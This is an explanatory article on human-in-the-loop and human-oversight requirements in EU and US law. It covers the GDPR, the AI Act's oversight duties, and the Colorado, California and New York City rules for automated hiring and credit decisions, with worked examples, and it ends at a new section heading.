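# Human-in-the-loop mandates in EU and US AI law: what they require and why

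## What is a human in the loop, and where did the legal requirement come from?

A human in the loop is a person who has to act on a machine's output before that output takes effect, such as a caseworker who confirms that a benefit should stop or a doctor who signs off a computer's reading of a scan. Human-in-the-loop mandates are laws that require such a person, or some weaker form of human involvement, when an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes or shapes decisions about people. The European Union has put these rules into its data protection law and into the AI Act, its general law on AI from 2024. In the United States, they come from presidential orders, agency policies and state statutes. Together, these rules cover hiring, credit, medical coverage, policing and the use of weapons. People often use the phrase for all of them, although many require only that somebody be able to stop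 the system or answer a complaint afterwards.

A refused loan in Finland shows the choices open to a lawmaker. In July 2015, the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties from a thinly populated rural area who was trying to buy building materials online. *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, published by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, describes the case. The company first said its decision needed no justification, then said it had relied on a statistical score from an outside service. The man had no record of missed payments, so the service scored him on his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue, giving fewer points to groups in which bad credit records were more common. Nobody looked at his income, and the application did not ask for it. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a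 Swedish speaker. Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice in March 2018 and backed its order with a conditional fine of €100,000. The ombudsman who had brought the case told Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, that other lenders seemed to be scoring applicants in much the same way.

The tribunal decided the case on discrimination law, but a rule about human involvement could have put a person at any of three stages. At the design stage, before the software went into use, somebody at the scoring service or the lender would have had to ask whether a mother tongue is a fit reason for deducting points. Between the score and the refusal, a loan officer would have had to look at the application and decide. After the refusal, an applicant who objected could have asked for a person to reconsider.

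A person in each of these places would have done different work. A loan officer who saw only the score could hardly have corrected it, because she had no income figures to check it against. Someone reviewing the decision afterward could have asked for payslips, but only from applicants who knew to complain. Someone changing the scoring itself would have reached every applicant, but would have done little for one whose circumstances the scoring rules didn't cover.

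### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The definitions that European officials most often start from are those of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. This was an independent group, set up by the European Commission, that published its guidelines on 8 April 2019, as Ó Fathaigh (2019) reported in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. In its passage on *Human Agency and Oversight* the group described three models:

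- **Human in the loop:** a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The group thought this "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases.
- **Human on the loop:** a person can intervene while the system is being designed, and monitors it once it runs.
- **Human in command:** a person oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its wider social and legal effects, and decides when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all.

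At a lender, the first model would let an officer intervene in any application. Under the second, staff would help set up the scoring and then monitor the pattern of refusals. Under the third, management would decide whether to score applicants by machine at all. The group added that the less oversight people can exercise, the more testing a system needs.

Usage has since changed. The group wrote of a capability to intervene, which an officer has even if she never uses it. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), gives the stricter meaning now common, in which the AI suggests and a person validates or corrects before anything happens. "On the loop" has largely lost its link to design. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), it covers people who act mainly as supervisors and intervene only when necessary. The stricter meanings are the useful ones for reading a statute.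 A human in the loop must act before the output has any effect, while a human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and can step in.

In February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper on artificial intelligence, a consultation document that informed the AI Act. Its section on oversight did not use terms such as "human in the loop". It described four forms that oversight might take, without claiming that the list was complete.

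| What the person does | The Commission's example | Where this puts the person |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews and validates the output before it takes effect | Rejecting a claim for social security benefits | Before the decision |
| Reviews the output after it has taken effect | Rejecting an application for a credit card | After the decision |
| Monitors the system as it runs and can intervene or switch it off | A stop button in a driverless car | Alongside the system |
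| Sets limits on its operation at the design stage | A driverless car that stops when poor visibility makes its sensors less reliable | In the design |

In the first two rows, the Commission wanted a person involved before a refusal of benefits but only after a refusal of a credit card, although a computer could issue either refusal in a moment. Its only guidance was that the right type and degree of oversight depends on the intended use and the effects on the people concerned. The reason is presumably that losing benefits is worse than going without a credit card. On that reasoning, the Finnish applicant, who wanted credit for building materials, would have had a human review only after the refusal.

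### Who owes the duty, and what it guards against

The *EU AI Act* (2024) divides its duties mainly between providers and deployers. It defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. In the Finnish case, the scoring service would be the provider and Svea Ekonomi the deployer, assuming that the scoring software counts as an AI system. US state laws usually call the provider a "developer".

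The division matters because one firm may understand the score while another refuses the loan. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret and said its business partners made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case noted that the lender could not explain the score either, because it did not have the information.

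A *solely automated decision* is one in which no person played a meaningful part. The standard example, given in the preamble to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. After a separate complaint about the lender Svea Ekonomi, Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman treated its online credit decisions as automated decisions of this kind under the GDPR, according to a notice on the European Data Protection Board's website, *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019). A decision can be solely automated even if a person signs it. Writing about an earlier version of the rule, the legal scholar Lee Bygrave argued in *Minding the machine* (2000) that a decision still rests solely on automation if it is formally a person's but nobody actively assessed the computer's result.

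That leads to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. For example, a loan officer might see that an applicant has ten years of steady salary but still refuse the loan because of a low score, so her review doesn't change the outcome.

### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

The European rule began with France's data protection law. Its final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), passed on 21 December 1977 and became law the following month. Article 2 barred courts from basing any decision that involved an appraisal of human conduct on automated processing that profiled the person. Public authorities and private firms could use such a profile, but not as the *sole* basis for their decision. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning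 behind automated results used against them.

So the French legislature introduced the word "solely", on which much of the later law depends, as a concession to banks and ministries, which it held to a looser standard than judges.

Few countries followed at first. Bygrave found similar provisions in Portugal's 1991 law and Spain's 1992 law, and hardly anywhere else. The rule spread when the EU wrote it into Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. Article 15 required member states to grant every person the right not to be subject to a decision that had legal or other significant effects and was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate things like creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work.

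The Commission had given two main reasons in its drafts, both quoted by Bygrave. In 1990 it wrote that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and lose that chance when an institution decides on their "data shadow" alone. In 1992 it added that a computer's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so officials may give it too much weight and abdicate their own responsibility. The 1992 draft thus described automation bias three decades before the AI Act used the term. But if officials tend to defer to the machine, requiring one in the process does not obviously help, unless something else makes that official exercise independent judgment.

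Concern for dignity also influenced these rules. *The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017) examines its role in their history, and Bygrave thought that being judged by a machine might, in some circumstances, be insulting enough by itself to count as a significant effect.

Article 15 was narrow in practice. Bygrave counted four conditions for the right to apply and likened it to "a house of cards" because it failed if any one of them was not met. A cash machine that refuses money to a customer with an empty account makes a fully automated decision, but it does not evaluate the customer's character, so the right did not apply. It would have applied to a refusal based on an automated analysis of the same customer's payment history. Member states could also choose how to implement the right. Belgium prohibited the decisions it covered, while Norway, which applies much EU law without being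 a member, left it to individuals to invoke the right. When someone did invoke it, the organisation had to review its criteria critically but did not have to change them.

The GDPR replaced the Directive in 2018. Article 22 of the GDPR kept the word "solely" and added an explicit right to obtain human intervention in automated decisions that it permits on the basis of contract or consent. The Directive had mentioned only arrangements that let people express their point of view.

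### The American line

In American law, a similar requirement came from the rules of government procedure. In 1970, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* established that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their payments. The state must give recipients timely notice with detailed reasons, and a chance to confront adverse witnesses and speak in person to the decision maker. The decision maker must be impartial, give reasons, and have had no part in making the determination under review. The case did not involve computers, and it required a person because someone had to conduct the hearing. But its requirement of an independent decision maker who was not involved earlier is stricter than anything in the European texts of the following decades, which did not specify who the human should be.

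Private lenders fall outside that rule because the constitutional guarantee of due process binds only governments. Congress instead required lenders to notify applicants. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a lender that refuses an applicant because of a credit report must say so and name the agency that supplied the report. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, the lender must also give its specific reasons or explain how to get them. An American lender could not lawfully have given Svea Ekonomi's first answer. Neither statute requires a person to make or review the decision, so a computer may refuse the loan and issue the reasons.

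Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, observed that Europe had embraced such a right in the GDPR and that American law was moving the same way, above all in criminal justice, though no jurisdiction had defined the right precisely. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argued more broadly that the law already affects, regularly and often badly, whether organisations keep people in the loop or take them out.

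The Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published on 4 October 2022, is the clearest American statement of the idea. The last of its five principles, "Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback", is that people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a person, where appropriate, and to reach someone who can quickly consider and remedy a problem. One of the cases behind this principle involved a large corporation whose software had dismissed workers without human review or appeal. For sensitive domains, the White House wanted additional human oversight, with training and assessment for the people who provide it. Training and assessment go further than a right to reach a person, because they address the risk that the human reviewer will also make mistakes.

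The Blueprint was not binding. The White House called it a white paper and acknowledged that some or all of its principles might not suit particular government uses.

### Two legal systems, two shapes

The European and American rules still differ in form. The EU has one regulation, the AI Act, that applies across sectors. The GDPR remains in force alongside it, so a European lender that scores applicants by machine may have to satisfy both. The United States has no equivalent federal statute. Presidents have issued orders governing federal agencies' own use of AI, states such as Colorado and California have adopted laws and rules for private firms, and bills introduced in Congress have not passed. An American applicant's right to a human reviewer therefore depends a good deal on which state she lives in and what kind of organization refused her.

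The EU AI Act, which uses the term "human oversight", also requires less than its reputation suggests. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, in the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems, the classes with the Act's strictest duties short of a ban, so that people can monitor, override and stop them. The article requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, and even there it allows exceptions for police and border authorities. A bank could therefore use a high-risk scoring system that turns applicants down without anyone approving each refusal and still comply with Article 14, provided that suitable staff could monitor the system and intervene. The bank would also have to check whether the GDPR allows those refusals.

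## Which uses of AI are serious enough to trigger a duty?

Few of these laws cover every use of AI. For most, coverage depends on both how much a decision matters to the person it concerns and how much of that decision comes from the machine. Suppose an employer receives 87 applications for one job. Software ranks the applicants, and a recruiter reads the list and picks ten to interview. Every law discussed below treats hiring as serious enough to trigger a duty. But under some of them the recruiter's involvement can put the software outside the law entirely, while under others it changes little or nothing.

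### How serious the decision is

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions with legal effects or "similarly significant" ones, and leaves regulators and courts to judge which decisions those are. The AI Act relies more on lists. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk in either of two ways. The first depends on Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws on things such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product already needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Software that reads medical scans often qualifies this way.

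The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, which lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The employment entry covers tools that target job advertisements, filter applications, evaluate candidates, or allocate tasks according to a worker's behaviour or personal traits. The credit entry covers scoring individuals but excludes fraud detection. Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, so the ranking tool in the example is presumptively high-risk before any employer has bought it. The duty of human oversight applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028, according to the online edition of Article 14 kept by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit.

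Colorado's and California's requirements start earlier, on 1 January 2027. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced a 2024 AI law that never took effect, and California's rules are regulations under the state's Consumer Privacy Act. Both govern automated decision-making technology (ADMT), but Colorado's law applies to "consequential decisions" and California's rules to "significant decisions". *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) sets the two lists of covered decisions side by side, and Annex III is a useful third list to compare with them.

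| Area | AI Act, Annex III | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring and work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Education | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lending and finance | Credit scoring of individuals | Yes | Yes |
| Housing | No separate entry | Yes | Yes |
| Healthcare | Public eligibility and emergency triage (medical devices fall under Annex I) | Yes | Yes |
| Insurance | Life and health only | Yes | No |
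| Public benefits | Yes | Yes | No |
| Policing, borders and courts | Yes | No separate entry | No |

Annex III of the EU AI Act oddly has no entry for tenant screening, which can trigger duties in Colorado or California. A landlord's screening tool might still be covered as credit scoring if it evaluates whether the tenant can pay. The gaps in California's rules follow partly from their parent statute, which governs businesses and not public agencies.

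Whether a duty applies depends on the kind of effect as well as the area. California's rules cover the "provision or denial" of a service. Colorado's also cover prices and other terms, if these are likely to materially limit a person's access. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gave the example of a tenant who has to pay a deposit of two months' rent instead of one because software scored her risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100. California's rules would probably not apply, because she still got the flat.

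Even a settled list leaves room to argue about what each item covers. The department's August draft defined financial services as activities such as making loans, moving money and providing accounts. The adopted definition also expressly included loan servicing and debt collection, as PYMNTS reported in *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). That brings in decisions about people who already have loans.

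Size matters only in California. Zweifel-Keegan puts the thresholds at roughly $28 million in annual revenue, personal information on 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing such information. An employer below all three can rank its 87 applicants and reject 77 of them with no person involved, and California's ADMT rules will not touch it. Colorado has no such exemption and includes nonprofits. (US federal agencies sort their own uses by yet another label, "high-impact AI".)

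### How much the machine decides

The GDPR's test is the narrowest because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automation. If the recruiter opens the applications and could well have chosen a different ten, the decision does not rest solely on automation. If she copies the top ten names into an email, it probably does, under Bygrave's reading of the older European rule. The word "solely" doesn't specify how much reading is enough, but under the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling, a score can itself count as the decision when someone else draws strongly on it.

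California's regulations apply to technology that serves to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. "Substantially" suggests that partial replacement would do. It mostly would not, because the regulations define the phrase as using the output to make a decision "without human involvement". In effect this is the European "solely" with a definition attached. The law firm Thompson Coburn, in *California's ADMT Rules Under the CCPA* (2026), sets out what human involvement requires. The reviewer must:

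- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output together with any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

All three conditions must hold. A recruiter who reads only the ranked list fails the second, however senior she is, so the tool counts as ADMT. If she understands the ranking, reads all 87 applications and has the final say on interviews, she meets all three and the tool is not ADMT.

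The intermediate case, in which she reads the applications of the top 20 and picks ten, is harder to classify. She has looked at other relevant information for those 20 but has seen only a rank for the 67 below them, and it is hard to see how their rejections involved a human in the regulations' sense. The three conditions do not settle whether the employer has made one decision about a shortlist or 87 decisions about people. The second reading fits better with rules that give rights to individuals, but an employer has an obvious reason to prefer the first.

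New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions in hiring and promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates, but the law does not require a person to make or review the decision. The city's consumer protection department narrowed "substantially assist or replace" by rule. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment. The law therefore does not cover a ranking tool if the recruiter gives the ranking, the CV and the cover letter equal weight.

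### When adding a person removes the duty

An employer in California or New York can therefore escape these duties by giving a recruiter a larger role. In California, if the recruiter is sufficiently involved, applicants lose notice, access to an explanation, and the opt-out or appeal. There is a case for this, because if a competent person has properly considered an application at the start, the applicant has already had much of what an appeal would give her.

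Employers decide for themselves whether their recruiters are meaningfully involved in a decision. Thompson Coburn advises businesses to list the tools that make significant decisions without such involvement, and to treat that list as their "practical compliance perimeter". This is sensible advice under the regulations, but if a manager overestimates the recruiter's involvement and leaves a tool off the list, applicants get no notice and have little reason to suspect that a tool ranked them.

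For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents that New York City's Local Law 144 requires. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. An employer with no audit on its website may not use an automated hiring tool, may have decided that its recruiters' role keeps the tool out of scope, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a condition the researchers called "null compliance". The researchers were therefore right not to conclude that nearly all the employers were breaking the law.

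Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, and a figure below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. They suggested that employers' discretion might also explain these high ratios, since those with worse results could conclude that they didn't have to publish. This is mostly a suspicion, since it rests on 18 audits. The study gives much stronger evidence of how little the public can see than of how many employers evade the law.

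The AI Act has an exit of its own, in Article 6(3), but a recruiter cannot open it so easily. A system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The provider has to fit the system into at least one of four categories:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
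- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The Act's preamble gives the example of software that checks whether the marks a teacher has already given depart from her usual pattern. A tool that spots duplicates among the 87 applications would qualify, and so would one that tidies the language of the recruiter's finished notes.

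A tool that ranks job applicants stays high-risk even if a recruiter reads every application and makes the final choice, because the exception for preparatory tasks never covers a system that profiles people. EU law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's personal aspects, such as performance at work or reliability. Ranking applicants on their suitability for a job clearly meets that definition.

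The provider still decides for itself whether its system qualifies for this exemption, and has to document why. But a regulator can establish from the system's design whether it profiles people. It would be harder to establish whether a recruiter in one office weighted a ranking at 30% or 50% in March, because that depends on her habits and quite possibly nobody wrote it down.

### Colorado's presumption

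Colorado's lawmakers kept a test that depends on the recruiter, but the state's Attorney General has put the burden of proof on the employer. The Act applies when an ADMT output "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than negligible) and must affect the outcome. The statute's examples include "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" (quoted in Ogletree Deakins, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan notes that incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

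Defining "negligible" was the hard part. In August 2026 the Colorado Attorney General proposed two versions and asked for comments. Under the stricter one in the *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" factor was negligible, and a factor did not become negligible just because others played a bigger part. A ranking that only decided who got the tenth interview could therefore still have counted. Under the more lenient version, an output could be negligible if independent factors played a "significantly larger role".

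Both versions presumed material influence in similar circumstances, and the privacy-law blog Byte Back (2026) thought they differed mainly in how an employer could rebut the presumption. The stricter version accepted, for example, proof that the recruiter had recorded her own judgment before she saw the output. The lenient version accepted proof that she had independently reviewed substantial other information consistent with the outcome, and had the authority and understanding to decide on that basis. Byte Back expected employers to find this easier to prove. The October interim draft adopted the lenient version.

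The Attorney General adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted wording at some length. Rule 6.2 presumes material influence if the output is something like a rank, score or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". In other words, once the recruiter has read the ranking, the rules assume that it mattered. Staney's account of the rebuttal evidence covers these points about the person who decided:

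- She independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output.
- She had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- She had the authority to conduct her own review.
- She had expertise in the subject.

Evidence that the employer's decision was inconsistent with the output also helps. Staney quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips: "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal."

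The rules include a hiring example similar to this one. A manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score while making the decision, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. She cannot rebut it if she hires the top name on a ranked list and looks at nothing else.

For the recruiter with 87 applicants, the time she spent reviewing them would matter a good deal. Reading every application for three minutes would take nearly four and a half hours. If her calendar shows an afternoon set aside and her notes refer to details in the applications, the employer has a fair case. It has almost no case if the system's log shows that she opened the list at 10:00 and sent ten invitations at 10:15. Interviewing applicants ranked 31st and 58th would help, though presumably not if she chose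 them without reading anything.

The rules are not yet in force. On 3 December Staney described them as adopted but not final. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a court has suspended enforcement because the AI company xAI sued the state over the earlier law in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). According to Staney, the suspension lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation.

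### Is Colorado's threshold too low?

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology firms, complained in *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026) that Colorado's "non-de minimis factor" is a far lower bar than California's "substantially replace", so a company working in both states has to run two compliance regimes. It wanted the rules to presume that the Act does not cover a general-purpose AI tool wherever a person keeps full authority over the decision. In September, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (Crenshaw, 2026) similarly asked the state to treat a person's power to approve, modify or reject a result as meaningful involvement.

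CCIA also worried about the number of review requests. Each adverse decision brings a notice and a right to ask for human review. If the Act covers minor decisions too, reviewers will have less time for the people who most need them. The worry has some force even in the hiring example, where one vacancy could produce 77 notices and, in principle, 77 requests for review.

The Chamber's sharpest objection was to the October draft's test for influence, which presumed influence when the decision-maker had seen the output and the outcome was consistent with it. A good recruiter and a good tool will often agree, so agreement does not show that the tool influenced the recruiter. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued that the presumption "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it" and weakens the incentive to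 have a person review anything. The adopted trigger, as Staney quotes it, depends on whether the deployer reviewed the output and does not mention agreement. That removes the penalty on accuracy that Crenshaw identified, but it also seems to make the presumption easier to trigger.

The bar is higher than it looks. *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, a law-firm analysis on the legal site Mondaq, judged "materially influence" a higher bar than the "substantial factor" test in the 2024 law. An AI system could meet that older test if it assisted a decision and was capable of altering it. Meeting the new bar also triggers fewer duties, because the new Act dropped its predecessor's requirements for impact assessments and a risk management policy, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*. Staney points out that the presumption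 determines only whether the Act covers the tool, not whether anyone discriminated.

The better reply concerns the burden of proof. CCIA itself gave as an example of "clear material influence" a tool that ranks applicants for an employer who interviews only those at the top. It also proposed asking whether the decision-maker "actually exercises discretion". Both sides therefore agree that the law should cover a recruiter who just takes the top ten and exempt one who decides for herself. They disagree about who must prove which kind of recruiter she was. The employer has her notes, her calendar and the system's logs, while a rejected applicant has only an email. If the state instead presumed that a person with authority to decide had used that authority, applicants could hardly ever prove otherwise, and outsiders in Colorado, as in New York, would probably be unable to tell which employers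 the law covers.

Some thought the draft too strict, but the privacy group EPIC, with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, urged stronger rules at the October hearing. The rules on rebuttal evidence do leave a gap. The stricter August version accepted a judgment that the recruiter had recorded before she saw the output, which is about the clearest evidence of independence an employer could produce. The adopted wording that Staney quotes doesn't require the judgment to come first. A recruiter who studies the ranking and then reads all 87 applications can apparently still rebut the presumption, even if knowing that an applicant came 80th affected how she read the application.

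## What does the EU AI Act require of those who build and use high-risk systems?

The EU AI Act's requirements begin with the provider, the firm that makes the software, which must build a system that people can oversee. The deployer, the organization that uses the system, must find suitable people to oversee it and support them. These requirements are mostly about what an overseer must be able to do, whereas Colorado's rules depend on what a recruiter did with a particular ranking.

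Credit scoring is a useful example because it triggers nearly all of these duties. Suppose a software firm sells a bank a system that scores consumer loan applicants from 0 to 100 and recommends refusing anyone below 40. A nurse who moved to the country eight months ago applies and scores 34, mostly because she has hardly any local credit history. A loan officer reads her payslips, thinks the score is wrong and grants the loan.

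### What the provider has to build

In the European Commission's consolidated text, the first of Article 14's five paragraphs requires the provider to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. A firm that gave loan officers no way to interpret a score of 34 would be unlikely to meet this duty just by advising the bank to be careful.

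Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and particularly risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy, so the overseer is partly a backstop. Article 9 of the 2024 Act, on risk management, has the same order of priorities. The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. If the scoring firm knows that its model misjudges people with short credit histories and could fix this with better data, it should not leave the problem to loan officers.

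Under the third paragraph, oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider may build them into the system, identify them for the deployer to carry out, or both. In the example, a built-in measure might be a screen that shows the main reasons for a score and blocks a refusal until an officer has opened the file. A measure for the bank might be a rule that an officer reassesses every applicant with less than a year of credit history. In both cases, the provider must identify the measure before it sells the system.

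The fourth paragraph lists five things that the provider must enable the overseer to do:

- **Understand and monitor.** She must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, and to spot anomalies and unexpected performance. The loan officer would need to know that scores are less reliable for people with short histories.
- **Stay aware of automation bias.** This applies particularly when the system gives recommendations to a person who decides.
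- **Interpret the output.** She should know, for instance, whether 34 is an estimate of the chance of repayment or a rank among applicants.
- **Override.** She must be able to disregard or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all in a given situation.
- **Stop.** She must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". For a scoring system this presumably means that applications go to staff for manual assessment, and that the software does not refuse everyone by default.

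The second ability, awareness of automation bias, is a weaker safeguard than the other four. A provider can check whether an override button works, but people who know about a bias can still be swayed by it. A firm could put a warning above every score and argue that it had complied, even if officers still accepted nearly all the recommendations.

Much of what the overseer knows will come from the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what they must include, such as the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the oversight measures, and how to collect and read the logs. The provider has to report how the system performs for specific groups only "when appropriate", but it must always disclose known or foreseeable circumstances of use that may lead to risks to fundamental rights. A firm that knew about the problem with short credit histories would therefore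 find it hard to justify omitting that problem.

### What the bank has to supply

*Article 26*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out the bank's main duties. The bank must use the system according to the instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An officer who understood the model but needed a director's signature for every override would arguably lack authority. If she could override the model but had no access to payslips, she would lack support, and perhaps also the means to use her competence.

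The Act places no duty on the loan officer. If she approves every recommendation without reading it, any breach is the bank's, because it chose, trained or supported her badly. The bank may decide how to organise its staff and resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. For example, it can appoint one specialist team or train every branch employee.

The bank must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, and it must monitor how the system works. If it has reason to think that the system, even when used as instructed, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authority without undue delay and suspend use. It must report a "serious incident" immediately. The Act defines that term to include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, so a discriminatory pattern of refusals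 could qualify even if nobody was physically hurt.

A bank is deemed to have met the monitoring duty if it complies with the internal-governance rules of EU financial law, but it must still assign competent people. How much this concession weakens monitoring depends on how closely financial supervisors examine scoring software, and the AI Act does not control how closely they do so.

Before first use, the bank also has to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires this of public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score individuals' credit or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A private employer that ranks job applicants generally owes no such assessment, although its software is just as much a high-risk system. The assessment has to cover:

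- the process in which the bank will use the system, and for how long and how often;
- the groups of people it is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them;
- how the bank will carry out human oversight, following the instructions for use;
- what the bank will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints.

The bank sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that supervises AI systems, and updates the assessment if something changes. The authority should therefore have a description on file of who oversees the scoring and how, but the bank does not have to show that the oversight works. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, which deals with public-sector deployers, argues that Article 27 is a minimum. On that reading, national authorities may scrutinise a system more rigorously before they use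 it, but they cannot add to the provider's duties, which are the same across the EU.

Parliament and the Council have since lightened some of these tasks. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets a deployer reuse parts of the impact assessment it has already made under data protection law. It also softened Article 4, which covers the AI literacy of all staff who work with AI. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level" of literacy. Now they must take measures to support its development but need not guarantee any specific level. Article 26 is unchanged, so the loan officer who oversees the scoring must still have the necessary training, even if her colleagues receive little.

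### From the design file to the override

The nurse's application passes through six steps, each with its own paper trail.

| Step | Who owes the duty | What the duty is | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Provider | Identify risks, test the system and provide for oversight | Risk-management and technical documentation |
| Sale | Provider | Assess the system's conformity and write instructions | Declaration of conformity, entry in the EU database, instructions for use |
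| Preparation | Bank | Assess the impact on rights, and assign trained people with authority | The assessment, the notice to the authority, staff and training records |
| Application | Bank | Tell the nurse that it uses a high-risk system on her | The notice and the system's log |
| Override | Bank | Have an officer who is able and allowed to override | The log, if it captures overrides, and the officer's notes, if she makes any |
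| Follow-up | Bank and provider | Monitor the system, report risks and suspend use if necessary | Logs, reports to the provider and the authority |

The provider has the most complete file, which it must prepare before selling the system and keep for ten years after putting the system on the market. Annex IV of the Act requires the file to include an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs. For credit scoring, though, the provider checks its own compliance without an outside body, so an authority may never open the file unless something goes wrong.

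The AI Act does not clearly require logs to show when a person overrides a high-risk system. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks, to the provider's monitoring after sale and to the deployer's own monitoring, but the Act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. Overrides are surely relevant to monitoring a scoring system, since a run of them would suggest a fault in the model. But a provider could argue that a log of inputs and scores is sufficient. If an officer accepts the system's score, the log might look the same whether she spent half an hour on the file or two seconds.

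Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks keep them as part of the documentation that financial law requires. An article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, predicted that the main test for deployers would be whether they could show how they use, monitor and log each system. Its author had worked with deployers preparing for the Act and often encountered the belief that all this "is the vendor's job". That belief is wrong, since in the table the bank alone owes the duties in three of the six steps and shares those in the last.

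The nurse would see little of this. The bank must tell her that she is subject to the system, whether it makes the decision or only assists. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of some decisions. She has no right under Articles 13, 14, 26 or 27 to see the instructions, the log or the name of the person who oversees the scoring.

### Two people for a face in the crowd

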